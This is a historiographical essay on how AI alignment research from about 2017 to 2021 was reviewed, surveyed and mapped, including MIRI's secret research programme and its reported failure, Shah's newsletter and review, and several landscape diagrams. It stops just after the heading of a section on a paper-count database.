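Larks found the new policy "very awkward to deal with". He thought some safety research might be too dangerous to publish. If donors refused to pay for anything they could not read, researchers would have a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. But if donors paid anyone who claimed to be doing important secret work, they would invite fraud. An organisation might also be quiet because it had failed to produce anything worth publishing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Secrecy could also hurt the rest of the field, because hiding its best work makes it look unproductive to people who might join it.

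Larks considered several solutions. Donors could rely on researchers with an exceptionally strict moral code that the donors understood and trusted. He did not think MIRI's staff met this standard, though he said the same of many other organisations. Employees might expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous results, but he raised this only as a hope.

Larks's most practical suggestion was for MIRI to let large donors read its secret work and tell smaller donors whether it deserved support. He added that MIRI might already be doing this without his knowledge.

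Trusted readers could at least have confirmed that the research existed and that people were working hard on it, but judging its value would have been much harder. Soares admitted that most people outside MIRI would probably see no practical use in the work, and that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments. Readers might therefore have judged the research too generously or too harshly, depending on whether they already accepted those arguments. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.4 million in 2018, but a historian cannot assume from the grant alone that Open Philanthropy's staff had read the work.

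The policy had no obvious immediate effect on donations. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors in the fundraiser, more than its first target of $500,000 but less than its second of $1.2 million. Its total income in 2018 was 12% lower than in 2017, which MIRI attributed to unusually large gifts of cryptocurrency at the end of 2017. Larks stopped donating because of the policy, but these totals do not show how many others did.

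### How the undisclosed research turned out

MIRI kept reporting briefly on its secret work, and its reports became steadily less hopeful. The table shows them alongside MIRI's spending on all its activities.

| Date | MIRI's description of the new research | MIRI's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Nobody involved expected it "to die soon" (Soares) | About $3.5 million expected for 2018 |
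| May 2019 | "Steady and significant" progress, but much slower than MIRI wanted (MIRI) | Just over $3.75 million in 2018 |
| December 2019 | Steady progress, but disappointing concrete results | $6 million in 2019, according to Larks |
| December 2020 | "Largely failed" | Slightly above $7.4 million in 2020 |

The last two descriptions come from MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Soares judged the project a failure, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

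Some staff were leaving MIRI as a result. Others were trying to rescue the research or had moved on to different experiments. MIRI continued its earlier public research on the theory of agents. Its leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the proposals they had seen from other groups.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gives a much milder summary. It reports "less concrete progress than we expected" and a decision to scale the work back, but its account of the update does not use the word "failed". A historian who read only the newsletter could easily mistake the end of MIRI's main project for an ordinary delay.

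MIRI published this unusually frank update in a winter when it held no formal fundraiser. It explained that it had already received strong support that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and wanted to wait until its plans were clearer before making its case to donors. The failure was therefore part of the reason there was no fundraiser. The lack of a fundraiser does not fully explain MIRI's frankness, because it had also admitted to disappointing results in December 2019, when it was trying to raise $1 million (MIRI, 2019).

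Larks noticed that earlier admission but gave it little weight. He thought organisations described their own progress differently mostly because some were more optimistic or keener to sell themselves. This is a sensible rule for comparing two organisations, but it works less well for comparing one organisation with its own past. MIRI had started out very hopeful, so its growing disappointment was, in hindsight, the best public evidence about the secret research.

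Otherwise Larks's opinion of the policy hardly changed in 2019. He added that many talented people in the past had spent years on pointless work in isolation. He also thought secrecy had probably made MIRI worse at engaging with academic philosophers. Two philosophers had criticised MIRI's theory of decision-making that year. Larks thought they had mostly missed the point, but they persuaded him that MIRI had misunderstood some of the academic work it was criticising.

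Larks again gave MIRI nothing in 2020. His review came out on 21 December, the same day as MIRI's update, so he probably had little time to take the update into account. By 2021 he was leaving donation decisions to a fund.

The failure supports Larks's decision to withhold his money, but it does not show that MIRI was dishonest or that its staff were idle. Difficult projects can fail even when researchers work openly. Still, the 2020 update contains no evidence that secrecy produced the faster progress Soares had predicted. Because the details stayed private, other researchers could not learn exactly what had gone wrong and might repeat the same mistakes.

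MIRI remained pessimistic about the field. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

### What a thin entry can mean

An organisation with a short entry in one of the reviews may have done little work, kept its work secret or produced something the reviewer did not count. Ought is an example of the third case. In 2018 it was building software and running experiments with people, and Larks noted that it was not trying to publish papers. He summarised only two works in its section, but that number is weak evidence of how busy its staff were.

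Larks also saw a similarity between MIRI's policy and OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI had predicted seven months earlier that it would publish less. OpenAI's secrecy is at least as serious a problem for historians as MIRI's. MIRI explained its policy at length and later reported that the hidden project had failed, but a short list of OpenAI papers doesn't show what its researchers had withheld.

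Later reviewers had no better access to such work. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, for example, openly leaves out secret research. This warns readers about the gap, but a historian needs other evidence to fill it. Budgets and staff numbers can show that an organisation was active, and its later reports may reveal what happened to a project. Interviews with former staff could also help, if they are free to talk.

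All three explanations were partly true of MIRI. It had published many short pieces in 2018 that Larks did not discuss, and it was keeping its most ambitious research private. That research also produced much less than MIRI had hoped, but MIRI did not know this yet, and readers of the 2018 review could not have known it.

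## Surveys arranged by research problem

Larks and the organisations themselves described alignment research one organisation at a time. A topic survey may combine several organisations' work in one paragraph and spread one organisation's work across many sections.

Shah wrote the most detailed topic survey of the period after almost two years of summarising new research every week.

### The Alignment Newsletter

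Shah sent the first issue of his newsletter on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test reader. A year later it had 889 subscribers, and Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks were helping to write it. Each issue summarised new papers and blog posts, often with the summariser's opinion. Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because people who write papers tend to think their own ideas are important. But one reader pointed out that he avoided strongly negative opinions, so a lack of criticism doesn't mean that Shah admired a paper.

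Shah kept all the summaries in a spreadsheet and suggested thinking of the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. Historians will probably find the spreadsheet more useful than the separate issues. He knew it had gaps. It did not cover research from before 2018, and he often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents in which MIRI specialised, because he found it hard to understand. He looked for new work in other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for finding papers, but by April 2019 he thought Twitter and Arxiv Sanity were becoming less useful for finding relevant work.

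The number of subscribers is a poor guide to the size of the field. Shah estimated that researchers on AI safety, strategy and policy could account for only 100 to 200 of the 889. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found that six were researchers with no obvious public interest in threats to human survival. He could not easily find five of the others.

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours. He calculated that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, including 300 to 400 that he would not otherwise have spent reading and summarising papers. Like Larks, he got little feedback. Readers commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks, so he was unsure how much good it did. He also considered the risk of a belief spreading through the field just because nearly everyone had read it in the newsletter. He was not very worried, because each issue contained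 so much that he expected readers to forget most of it.

One reader asked for a yearly, or perhaps quarterly, summary of the most important papers. Shah suggested using Larks's annual review to choose papers and then looking them up in the spreadsheet, which would also give the reader a second opinion on what mattered. Later Ben Pace suggested that Shah write a review himself, and a short version of that review became issue 84 of the newsletter in January 2020. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which had reached issue 173 by July 2022.

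### Shah's review of 2018–19

Shah wrote *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* in two versions, a summary of about 1,600 words and a full text of about 8,300. He linked to more than 300 of the roughly 500 articles he had to choose from. That is fewer than 28 words of the full text per link, so many articles got a sentence or less. Larks's source list for 2019 has only about 110 entries, but he often gave a paper a whole paragraph.

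The headings of the shorter version show how Shah divided the field:

| Heading | Main question or content |
|---|---|
| Basic analysis of AI risk | Why might advanced AI be dangerous, and why might it not be? |
| Agency and optimization | What is an agent, and could training produce one with the wrong goal? |
| Value learning | Can a machine work out what people want from what they do? |
| Robustness | How can a system avoid disastrous mistakes in unfamiliar situations? |
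| Scaling to superhuman abilities | How can people train systems more capable than themselves? |
| Universality | Would the people supervising a system know everything it knows? |
| Interpretability | What is going on inside a trained system? |
| Impact regularization | How can designers limit a system's side effects? |
| Causal modeling | What does an agent have reason to observe or control? |
| Oracles | Can a system that only makes predictions still cause harm? |
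| Decision theory | Links to arguments about how an agent should choose |
| Forecasting | How suddenly will AI improve, and how can people predict it? |
| AI Progress | Selected results, such as game-playing systems and language models |
| Field building | Other overviews, events and news about organisations |

The length of a section partly reflects what Shah knew. He did not follow decision theory closely, so he listed links instead of writing a summary. He also said he had barely touched on interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy (work on guaranteeing that autonomous machines behave safely), mainly because he had not kept up with them.

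In practice he covered these four subjects unevenly. He gave several paragraphs to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that a person would ignore but that make an AI system give a completely different answer. He reported, for instance, that image classifiers were using real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Interpretability got a short section on its possible uses, with one suggested paper. Uncertainty estimation and assured autonomy got no section.

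Shah also preferred conceptual insight to better scores, so a new argument about what "side effects" means could get several sentences, while a training method that worked noticeably better might get only a link. The review is good evidence of what alignment researchers were arguing about in 2019, but weaker evidence of which techniques were improving.

By default, Shah tried to explain each idea in a way its authors would accept, and he put his own opinions in italics. In a plain-text copy, readers can identify those opinions only where he wrote "I". His rule was to leave out names, but he made a few exceptions. For example, he named MIRI to distinguish its strict definition of corrigibility from the looser one he preferred. In the looser sense, a corrigible system does not try to deceive people, asks when it is unsure and lets them shut it down.

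### An argument across several organisations

Shah thought of the literature as a network of related posts, and he ordered his sections to show the links he found most important. The full text therefore reads as a fairly continuous argument, especially in the middle.

He began that part with robustness. Preventing every mistake seemed too much to ask, so he suggested that researchers at least ensure that a system always tries to do what people want. Corrigibility is one way to achieve this, but ordinary machine learning can only make a system corrigible on average, and a single failure might be catastrophic. One proposal was to train a second system to search for situations in which the first would misbehave, then train the first to behave well in them.

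The second system should ideally be more capable than the first, so it is unclear how people could supervise it. Iterated amplification and debate are two possible methods. Both are meant to approximate the answer that an enormous tree of people would reach if each worked on a small part of the question. They therefore depend on the hypothesis that people can split any task they care about in this way. Shah concluded that either both methods would probably work or neither would.

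Larks covered much of the same research under OpenAI and Ought, which was testing amplification. He described what Ought was doing and how much it spent. Shah explained that a bad result in such experiments would also count against debate, but did not mention that Ought was running them. A historian needs both reviews to see why a small non-profit's experiments mattered to OpenAI.

But this line of argument is partly Shah's own. He chose which links to emphasise and warned that the order did not show what he considered most important. The researchers he cited may not have thought of their papers as steps in a single plan.

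The shorter version omits some of the reasoning. In it, Shah wrote that learning people's values is hard because a machine must separate what they want from their mistakes. One reader saw the danger of treating intended behaviour as a mistake. A machine might watch a mother care for her disabled child, decide that she really wanted to spread her genes and was doing it badly, and "help" by taking resources away from the child. But the reader asked why the opposite error would be so bad, since a machine that treated all her behaviour as intentional would just copy her. Shah agreed and pointed to the full text, which explained that the hard part is doing better than people rather than matching them.

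### Surveys for academics and new researchers

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* for readers who expected a conventional academic survey. They defined their terms, cited authors and dates for nearly every claim, and drew on much older work than Shah did, in one case by David Hume. They aimed to provide an accessible and current collection of references. They covered what AGI might be like, when it might arrive, what could go wrong, how to design it safely and what governments were doing about it.

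"AGI Safety Literature Review" begins by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Marcus Hutter, one of its authors, had proposed this definition with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. By this definition, the most intelligent possible agent is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter, and the survey includes many papers that extend AIXI to questions such as what happens when an agent can modify itself. The survey also covers critics who doubted that AGI would be an agent at all. Still, a different team would probably have given AIXI less space.

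Organisations remain visible in this survey, unlike in Shah's. Everitt and colleagues compared published research agendas, found seven groups of problems that came up repeatedly, and drew a diagram connecting the problems to the organisations. The groups were:

- giving an AGI the right goals;
- making sure it keeps them;
- making sure it lets people correct it;
- protecting it from attack;
- avoiding fatal mistakes while it learns;
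- understanding its decisions;
- dealing with its effects on society.

This comparison is useful because different organisations had different names for similar problems. MIRI's "error-tolerant design", for instance, was related to DeepMind's work on interrupting an agent safely. But some of the connections depend on the authors' interpretation. They inferred the agendas shown in the diagram for CHAI, FHI and their own university from recent papers. They also labelled "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as OpenAI's agenda, although people from other organisations had helped to write it.

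Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", wrote his own overview as a Google document in October 2019. He wanted to give people who knew machine learning a set of promising topics and explain why each was worth studying. He included topics that did not excite him if he thought other people's enthusiasm was reasonable, and he did not try to make the references complete.

He divided the work into four parts. The first was the technical alignment problem, which included learning what people want and acting cautiously when unsure. The second was detecting failures in advance, including through interpretability, which Shah had mostly left aside. The third was learning from experience which methods are reliable. The fourth was safely combining many components in a project that might involve more than 100 engineers and 300,000 lines of code. Neither Shah nor Everitt and his co-authors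 had a main section on this problem.

Steinhardt described work that needed doing, so some topics in his overview may have had hardly anyone working on them. He also warned that some of his judgements were probably wrong and that an hour's conversation with the right person could change his mind. Larks thought the overview was excellent, though a little thin on MIRI's kind of research. He recommended it to readers who wanted to contribute technically because, unlike his own review, it was organised by topic and covered earlier work. Shah mentioned it in only one sentence of his section on field building and did not name Steinhardt.

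### The same researcher on two podcasts

In the Future of Life Institute's April 2019 interview, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, Shah went through the technical research organisations one by one and explained their approaches, instead of organising the field by problem. The interview is therefore a better source than his review for what he thought each group was trying to do.

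Shah returned to the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2020 with Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of OpenAI's amplification paper. Their episode, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), concentrated on the state of current research and the two guests' opinions of it. They sometimes disagreed, and Shah titled the newsletter issue about the episode "Buck and I discuss/argue about AI Alignment". In the review he had mostly tried to represent other people fairly, so the second podcast is a better source for his own opinions.

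Shah also gave a talk based on the review, *What's been happening in AI alignment*, which covered conceptual progress over the previous two years. Within about a year he had described much the same research both by organisation and by topic, which suggests that he chose the arrangement to suit his audience more than to reflect a fixed view of how the field was divided.

### Three lines of research in two reviews

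Larks published his 2019 edition about a month before Shah's review, and both covered the following three subjects.

| Subject | Larks's placement | Shah's placement | Only in Larks | Only in Shah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a collection of services | FHI | Basic analysis of AI risk | Author and employer; difficulty of summarising the report | Replies to critics; possible new risks |
| Mesa-optimisation | MIRI | Agency and optimization | Authors' organisations; effect of more varied environments | Later dispute over the definition |
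| Limiting side effects | CHAI | Impact regularization | Details of the randomly chosen goals | Connection to DeepMind's method; doubts about its use |

Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services was circulating before he published his long report in January 2019. Everitt and colleagues had cited a private communication from him in 2017, along with the objection that people would be tempted to turn such tools into more general agents. Larks found the report so dense that he struggled to summarise it. He also doubted its conclusion, because systems built to do everything often beat systems whose structure people designed.

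Shah reported a similar objection and an answer to it, which was that people had once had the same worry about firms growing too large under capitalism. He added that Drexler's picture was not necessarily safe, since it made the traditional dangers less likely but might make others worse. A historian could use the three surveys to follow the idea from a private conversation to a public argument.

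For mesa-optimisation, Larks summarised the original paper and compared the problem to a corporation that rewards its subsidiaries for their profits. Shah also covered the discussion that followed. Some researchers thought the real danger was that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations while its goals would not, and that they could explain this without the poorly understood word "optimisation". Others wanted to keep the word. Shah pointed out that the original definition described a specific mechanism, which gave researchers something to test but would mislead them if the danger had a different cause. Larks's review had no obvious place for this dispute, because it was not the output of any one organisation.

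On the third subject, a topic survey answers a donor reviewer's question. Larks was impressed that Alex Turner and colleagues could discourage harmful actions by giving an agent randomly chosen goals, but he did not really understand why it worked and guessed that many different goals have something in common. Shah's fuller explanation was that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a penalty for gaining power might prevent a disaster even if the designers cannot say exactly what people value.

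Shah also discussed this method alongside DeepMind's relative reachability, which Larks had reviewed a year earlier in a different organisation's section. The two use similar calculations, but relative reachability measures how many states of the world an agent can still reach, while this method measures how well the agent can still achieve various goals. Shah mentioned doubts, which Larks did not discuss, that either would work as a last line of defence.

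Larks sometimes recorded evidence that Shah left out. For example, Larks reviewed Ryan Carey's experiments on quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best 1/Q of the actions that a trusted starting policy might take, while Shah explained only the theory. In theory, the method can multiply the risk of failure by up to Q. With Q = 5, a policy with a 1% risk could have a risk of up to 5% after one round and 25% after two. After three rounds the limit is 125%, so it no longer guarantees anything. This explains why it isn't safe to keep repeating the method, but a reader also needs Carey's results to know how well one round works.

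Larks's OpenAI section omits a paper that applied learning from human preferences to language models. Shah probably included it, but only in half a line, in a list of practical work on preferences, and without naming its authors. A historian who did not already know about the paper could easily miss it in both reviews.

Larks had put Michael Cohen's design for an AGI in a sealed box under "Other Research". It did not fit Shah's headings either, so Shah added it at the end of his technical sections.

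Shah used Larks's annual reviews to judge his own coverage. In his newsletter, he called the 2020 edition "a stark demonstration of how much work *doesn't* get covered" in the newsletter, and he had said nearly the same about the 2019 edition. Much of the difference was deliberate, since Shah concentrated on technical alignment and Larks included other threats to humanity. For example, none of the eleven works that Larks summarised under CSER in 2019 was about technical alignment, and their subjects included climate negotiations and animal feed. But the missing work on agent foundations was well within Shah's subject, and he had left it out because he found it difficult.

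## What the landscape diagrams show

Someone who draws a diagram of a research field has to put each line of research in a box and decide whether to connect the boxes, while a writer can be vague about how they are related. Several people who knew the field well drew such diagrams between 2017 and 2021. Their diagrams were very different because they were asking different questions.

### The Future of Life Institute's map

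Richard Mallah, who directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), made the earliest of the main maps. He wrote the text behind it, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), for discussion at FLI's Beneficial AI conference, and cited almost 500 works. Each box on the map is a research topic, such as an open problem or a technique. Each branch connects a narrow topic to the broader one it belongs to.

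The first version covered only technical research and had five main branches. The middle column of the table paraphrases descriptions in Forbes (2018), and the last column gives Mallah's own labels.

| Main branch | Meaning | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Mathematical and philosophical problems that affect several kinds of safety | Foundations of rational agency; consistent decision making; projecting behavioral bounds |
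| Verification | Proving that a system matches its formal specification | Formal software verification; automated vulnerability finding; verification of intelligent systems; verification of recursive self-improvement; implementation testing |
| Validation | Making sure that the specification is the right one | Averting instrumental incentives; avoiding reward hacking; value alignment; increasing contextual awareness; psychological analogues; testing and quality assurance |
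| Security | Applying computer security to AI | Standard IT security; red team analysis; tripwires; containment; handling improper external behavior; privileged biases; norm denial of service; misuse risk |
| Control | Keeping advanced systems under their operators' control | Computational deference; oversight |

The five branches and these 24 topics make up the map's top two levels. The label "norm denial of service" refers to an agent breaking a rule so many times in quick succession that the system meant to repair the damage cannot keep up.

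Some branches go down six levels. In the interactive version, *AI Safety Research Landscape*, orange lines also connect related topics, and readers can move the mouse over a line to see an explanation. Mallah's text connects related topics with notes such as "See section Goal Stability".

The top-level categories of verification, validation, security and control came from the Future of Life Institute's earlier work on research priorities. An engineer might consider them for almost any system, so they show little about how alignment researchers grouped themselves. For the lower levels, Mallah borrowed heavily from two MIRI research agendas and from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". "Vingean reflection", for example, was MIRI's term for how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

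A reader who knows this vocabulary can spot MIRI's influence, but the map has no box for MIRI or any other organisation. In slides from January 2017, Krakovna (2017) directed people to the map and then listed the research teams separately.

FLI later added branches for ethics and governance and called the result the *Value Alignment Research Landscape*. FLI argued that people had to decide what intelligent machines should be for and what rules and policies should apply to them, as well as how to build them. The page is undated, but FLI must have added the two branches between January 2017 and September 2018, when Forbes described all seven. In an undated note to one of its podcast episodes, FLI called the map "preliminary".

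Mallah and his colleague Lucas Perry presented the map in Boston in October 2018. According to Long Now Boston's *The Knife Edge of Value Alignment in AI* (2018), it was an inventory of research that people were doing or ought to be doing. A box on the map therefore doesn't prove that anyone was working on that topic. For instance, Mallah included misuse of AI by its operators but described technical work on that problem as "very underexplored".

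The size of a branch is just as unreliable a guide to how many people worked on it. Validation takes up about 19 of the roughly 34 pages Mallah wrote on the five branches, and verification about three, mostly because he put nearly everything about giving a machine the right goals under validation.

### Christiano's division of the problem

Paul Christiano drew his diagram for "Current Work in AI Alignment", a talk at an effective altruism conference in 2019, and posted the main slide in *AI alignment landscape*. Each box is part of a problem, and the lines divide a larger problem into smaller ones. Christiano divided the overall aim of making AI go well into alignment (AI systems try to do what people want), competence (they are good at it) and coping with the effects of AI on the world.

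He did not develop these three parts equally. The path to his own research runs through alignment:

1. An aligned system may cost more or perform worse than an unaligned one. Christiano called this extra cost the "alignment tax". Society can become more willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it.
2. To reduce the tax, researchers can develop kinds of AI that are easier to align, or find ways to align the kinds that already exist.
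3. Existing methods include learning, planning and deduction. Christiano concentrated on learning.
4. A learning system needs a training objective that matches what people want (outer alignment), and it must really adopt that objective (inner alignment).
5. If a human teacher cannot judge a task well enough to supply the objective, one solution is to build a better teacher. Iterated amplification is a way to do this.

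Christiano highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time, which makes his diagram unusually easy to interpret. A reader can see that it becomes more detailed near his own work, so the lack of detail under competence does not mean the subject was small or simple.

In his newsletter summary of the slide, Shah noted that Christiano applied the idea of a tax only to alignment. Shah expected that coping with AI's effects would also take extra work, and he suspected that Christiano had run out of space.

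Shah also pointed out that policy work appears in two places on Christiano's diagram, since it can help society pay the tax or cope with AI's effects. His example was OpenAI's decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2. The debate over that decision had encouraged research on detecting machine-written text and helped researchers coordinate on when not to release a model, two results that belong on different branches.

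No organisation appears in the breakdown. Christiano would have been hard to place on a map of institutions. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, described him as a member of OpenAI's safety team, a research associate at FHI and a board member at Ought. The diagram shows how he thought about the problem, not the plan of any of these organisations.

### Cottier and Shah's disputed hypotheses

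In *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah tried to show why researchers disagreed. The boxes in their diagram contain hypotheses, problems, scenarios and approaches. An arrow means that one thing is evidence for another or loosely related to it, not that there is a strict logical step between them. Some arrows are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", for the answers a reader might give to the question in the box.

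One of the 15 hypotheses the post discusses is that the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing its own goals. People who accept this have more reason to fear a superintelligent system that resists correction, and to want something close to a mathematical proof that it is safe. Those who reject it can more easily rely on noticing problems and fixing them as they arise.

Another hypothesis is that existing machine learning methods could lead to AGI without fundamental changes. Someone who doubts this may prefer basic research on what intelligence and agency are, because work on present methods might prove irrelevant. Even someone who accepts it may prefer basic research if they think alignment needs deeper insights than building capable systems does. Cottier and Shah connected research agendas to the beliefs that would justify them.

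The comments on the diagram mention MIRI once, as the group most associated with the belief that a catastrophic failure would be almost impossible to recognise in advance. Otherwise they describe what "some" or "others" think. A historian can use the diagram to understand the position of someone who has stated their beliefs elsewhere, but not to find out what most people at DeepMind or OpenAI believed.

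In their comments, Cottier and Shah thought that many researchers still expected AI to improve in a sudden leap, but that the share who did had fallen significantly over the previous few years. They credited the writing of Christiano and Katja Grace as a key influence. They could not tell whether people had changed their minds or newcomers held different views, and they gave no survey figures, so this is evidence only of what two insiders had noticed.

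Cottier and Shah also chose the hypotheses according to their own interests, and left out premises they considered important but uncontroversial, such as the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. An idea may therefore be missing from the diagram because nearly everybody accepted it. One reader pointed out that the post was mostly about technical questions and accidents, and wanted it to cover misuse and the behaviour of AI researchers as well.

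Readers should also be careful with individual arrows. One commenter asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AGI to a scenario in which AI systems outcompete humans economically. The author replied some months later that they could not be certain of the original reason, and that a different connection the commenter had suggested was not strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget".

Cottier and Shah published the post on 15 August 2019. CHAI announced it on its website twelve days later, in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019), because Shah was a PhD student there. Cottier and Shah intended the diagram to help people with different positions talk to one another, not to represent CHAI's position.

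### Nanda's five motives

Neel Nanda had spent months trying to get into alignment research and had found the field confusing. In his overview of December 2021 he used headings instead of boxes and arrows, and grouped research by the reason someone might have for doing it. He described five motives:

- **Addressing threat models.** Researchers start with a specific story about how AI could cause a catastrophe and try to prevent it.
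- **Agendas to build safe AGI.** They make a plan for building a safe system and test its weaknesses.
- **Robustly good approaches.** They do work that should help in many possible futures, such as learning to understand what happens inside a model.
- **Deconfusion.** They try to clarify ideas such as intelligence and goals before relying on them.
- **Field-building.** They help more people do useful research.

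This arrangement shows researchers' motives, which the other maps leave out. Two people may study the same neural network, one because she fears it will deceive its makers and the other because he thinks understanding models will be useful whatever happens. FLI's map would put both under interpretability, but Nanda gave newcomers a way to see why their priorities might differ.

Nanda placed each piece of research under the motive that seemed to fit it best, so the categories reflect his interpretation of other people's reasons. He received many comments before publishing, which makes it less likely that he badly misunderstood a major approach, but readers still disputed his choices. One objected that he had named only three agendas for building safe AGI and had left out work on corrigibility. Another thought he should have covered research on AI modelled on the human brain.

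A reader also asked how the field's resources were divided among the approaches. Nanda replied that this was "very hard to say". He said he was personally most excited about inner alignment and interpretability and wanted both to get more resources, but expected other people to give wildly different answers. His preference is not surprising, since his new job at Anthropic was in interpretability. The exchange matters to a historian mainly because it shows that Nanda, whose overview was one of the most careful of 2021, did not know how many people or how much money each of his categories represented.

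### Iterated amplification on four maps

Christiano's proposal is a useful test because it was old enough to appear in some form on all four maps. Under the proposal, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of an AI system (amplification), and researchers then train a new system to give those answers directly (distillation).

| Map | The author's question | Where iterated amplification goes |
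|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2017 | Which research topics could make AI safer? | Amplification under validation; distillation under control |
| Christiano, 2019 | Which part of the problem does this work solve? | Near the end of the alignment branch, as a way to build a better teacher |
| Cottier and Shah, 2019 | What would someone need to believe to favour this work? | With people who think machine learning can lead to AGI and that nearly corrigible systems tend to correct themselves |
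| Nanda, 2021 | Why do researchers think this work will help? | One of three agendas for building safe AGI, with debate and CHAI's work on assisting people whose goals are uncertain |

The FLI map, the oddest of the diagrams, puts the two halves of one proposal in separate categories. Mallah put "capability amplification" under value specification, the part of validation concerned with stating values fairly directly, next to attempts to program ethical rules. He put "capability distillation" under oversight because a compact copy of a system might be easier to control. His text doesn't cross-reference the two entries, so readers could study both without realising that they belonged together.

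Mallah separated some related ideas because he put methods that shape a system's goals in advance under validation, and methods that people use while the system is running under control. He therefore listed techniques for learning human judgement on both branches, though in that case he connected the two entries. Christiano was one of 15 people who gave feedback on the document, which shows that a researcher could comment on a map without his work ending up where he would have put it.

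On the Cottier–Shah diagram, amplification depends on a chain of beliefs. Christiano wanted to align systems built with ordinary machine learning, so his approach assumes those methods can produce AGI. He also hoped that a nearly corrigible system would help people find and fix its remaining faults. If it didn't, small errors could grow as researchers repeated the amplification and distillation steps. The diagram shows why someone at MIRI might reject amplification without finding any technical mistake in it.

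The treatment of debate also varies between sources. It is absent from the 2017 text because Irving, Christiano and Amodei first proposed it in 2018. Nanda listed it separately from amplification, as a different plan for building safe AGI. In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah discussed the two together because they relied on the same assumption about splitting up difficult tasks. Someone counting agendas would therefore count these as two in Nanda's list but could reasonably count them as one in Shah's review.

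The word "alignment" covers more of the field in some maps than in others. FLI used "value alignment" for its entire seven-branch map, but in the earlier version value alignment was only one of six topics under validation. Christiano made alignment one of three main parts and put the reliability of a well-meaning system under competence. Cottier and Shah warned that their definition of alignment changed between parts of the diagram, from a system that reliably does what its overseer intends to one that only tries to. A historian has to check which meaning each author used before comparing the share of research that two maps give to alignment.

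### People and papers behind the boxes

All four maps are good evidence of how a well-informed person divided the field at a particular time, and of which distinctions that person thought newcomers or colleagues were missing, but they are poor evidence of how much work was going on. A diagram can use boxes of the same size for projects with very different numbers of staff. In their 2022 overview, Larsen and Lifland gave rough staff numbers, including the equivalent of about two full-time researchers on a theoretical project called Selection Theorems, four to six people on Team Shard, which studied how training produces a system's values, and about ten on a single project about truthful AI.

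The maps are no better as a record of results. Mallah wrote that the vast majority of the techniques he listed were still exploratory, so a box may represent a tested method or little more than a suggestion. His long bibliography helps by showing which works he had in mind, but many of them came from general computer science and were unrelated to the organisations in Larks's reviews. Cottier and Shah gave reading lists for a similar purpose. A reader can use these references to identify the researchers behind a map's entries, and then look up their employers at the time.

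### How the maps aged

A diagram can stay online for years without any sign that it is old. In about January 2021, someone who found FLI's map useful noticed that the document behind it dated from January 2017 and could not find a newer one. They asked in *Updates on FLI's Value Aligment Map* whether anyone had reviewed the map or planned to update it.

A volunteer who had worked on the next version replied that he knew of no review apart from the feedback Mallah had received while writing. Mallah had hoped to produce a larger reference work with help from universities and companies, but the project had wound down. The volunteer had overestimated his web development skills and his ability to work during a lockdown, and stopped in April 2021. Another reader thought the map was as complete as an encyclopedia entry, but called it "one person's really good shot" and said it had little about research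 in progress.

The person who asked the question wanted a map that also included laboratories, researchers and papers. Such a map would have been far more useful to historians but much harder to maintain, because people change employers more often than the basic problems change.

A label can stay in use after its meaning has changed. In 2017 Mallah put "scalable oversight" two levels below control and used it mainly for ways to train a system when human feedback is scarce or expensive. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a researcher at CHAI, makes the phrase a prominent heading for cases in which people cannot directly evaluate what a system does. That heading would presumably cover amplification, which Mallah had placed elsewhere. Someone who searched both documents for the phrase might wrongly conclude that the research had hardly changed. The CHAI researcher warned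 that the list was probably biased towards familiar areas, as Christiano had done in effect by highlighting his own boxes.

Nanda never completed his overview. He published a shortened version of about 4,000 words and planned to follow it with a full series based on a draft of about 25,000 words. He later added a link to the draft and a note that the series would "likely be eternally incomplete".

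## Counting papers and citations by organisation

The landscape maps could not show how much work each organisation did, and Larks's entries depended partly on how much he had time to read. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel tried to measure output more systematically by collecting as many papers as they could find and counting them. Their post has a forum timestamp of 22 December 2020, one day after Larks's edition for that year.

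The database was a small project. Riedel called himself a layman in the field and said that Deibel had no technical expertise in it either. He answered questions about the database for *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of text-sorting tasks for AI models, and explained that he had volunteered his time and paid Deibel $20 an hour from his own money. He said they had gathered the papers "haphazardly" in 2019 and 2020, and had undoubtedly missed many and made mistakes in applying their own rules.

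### What the database contains

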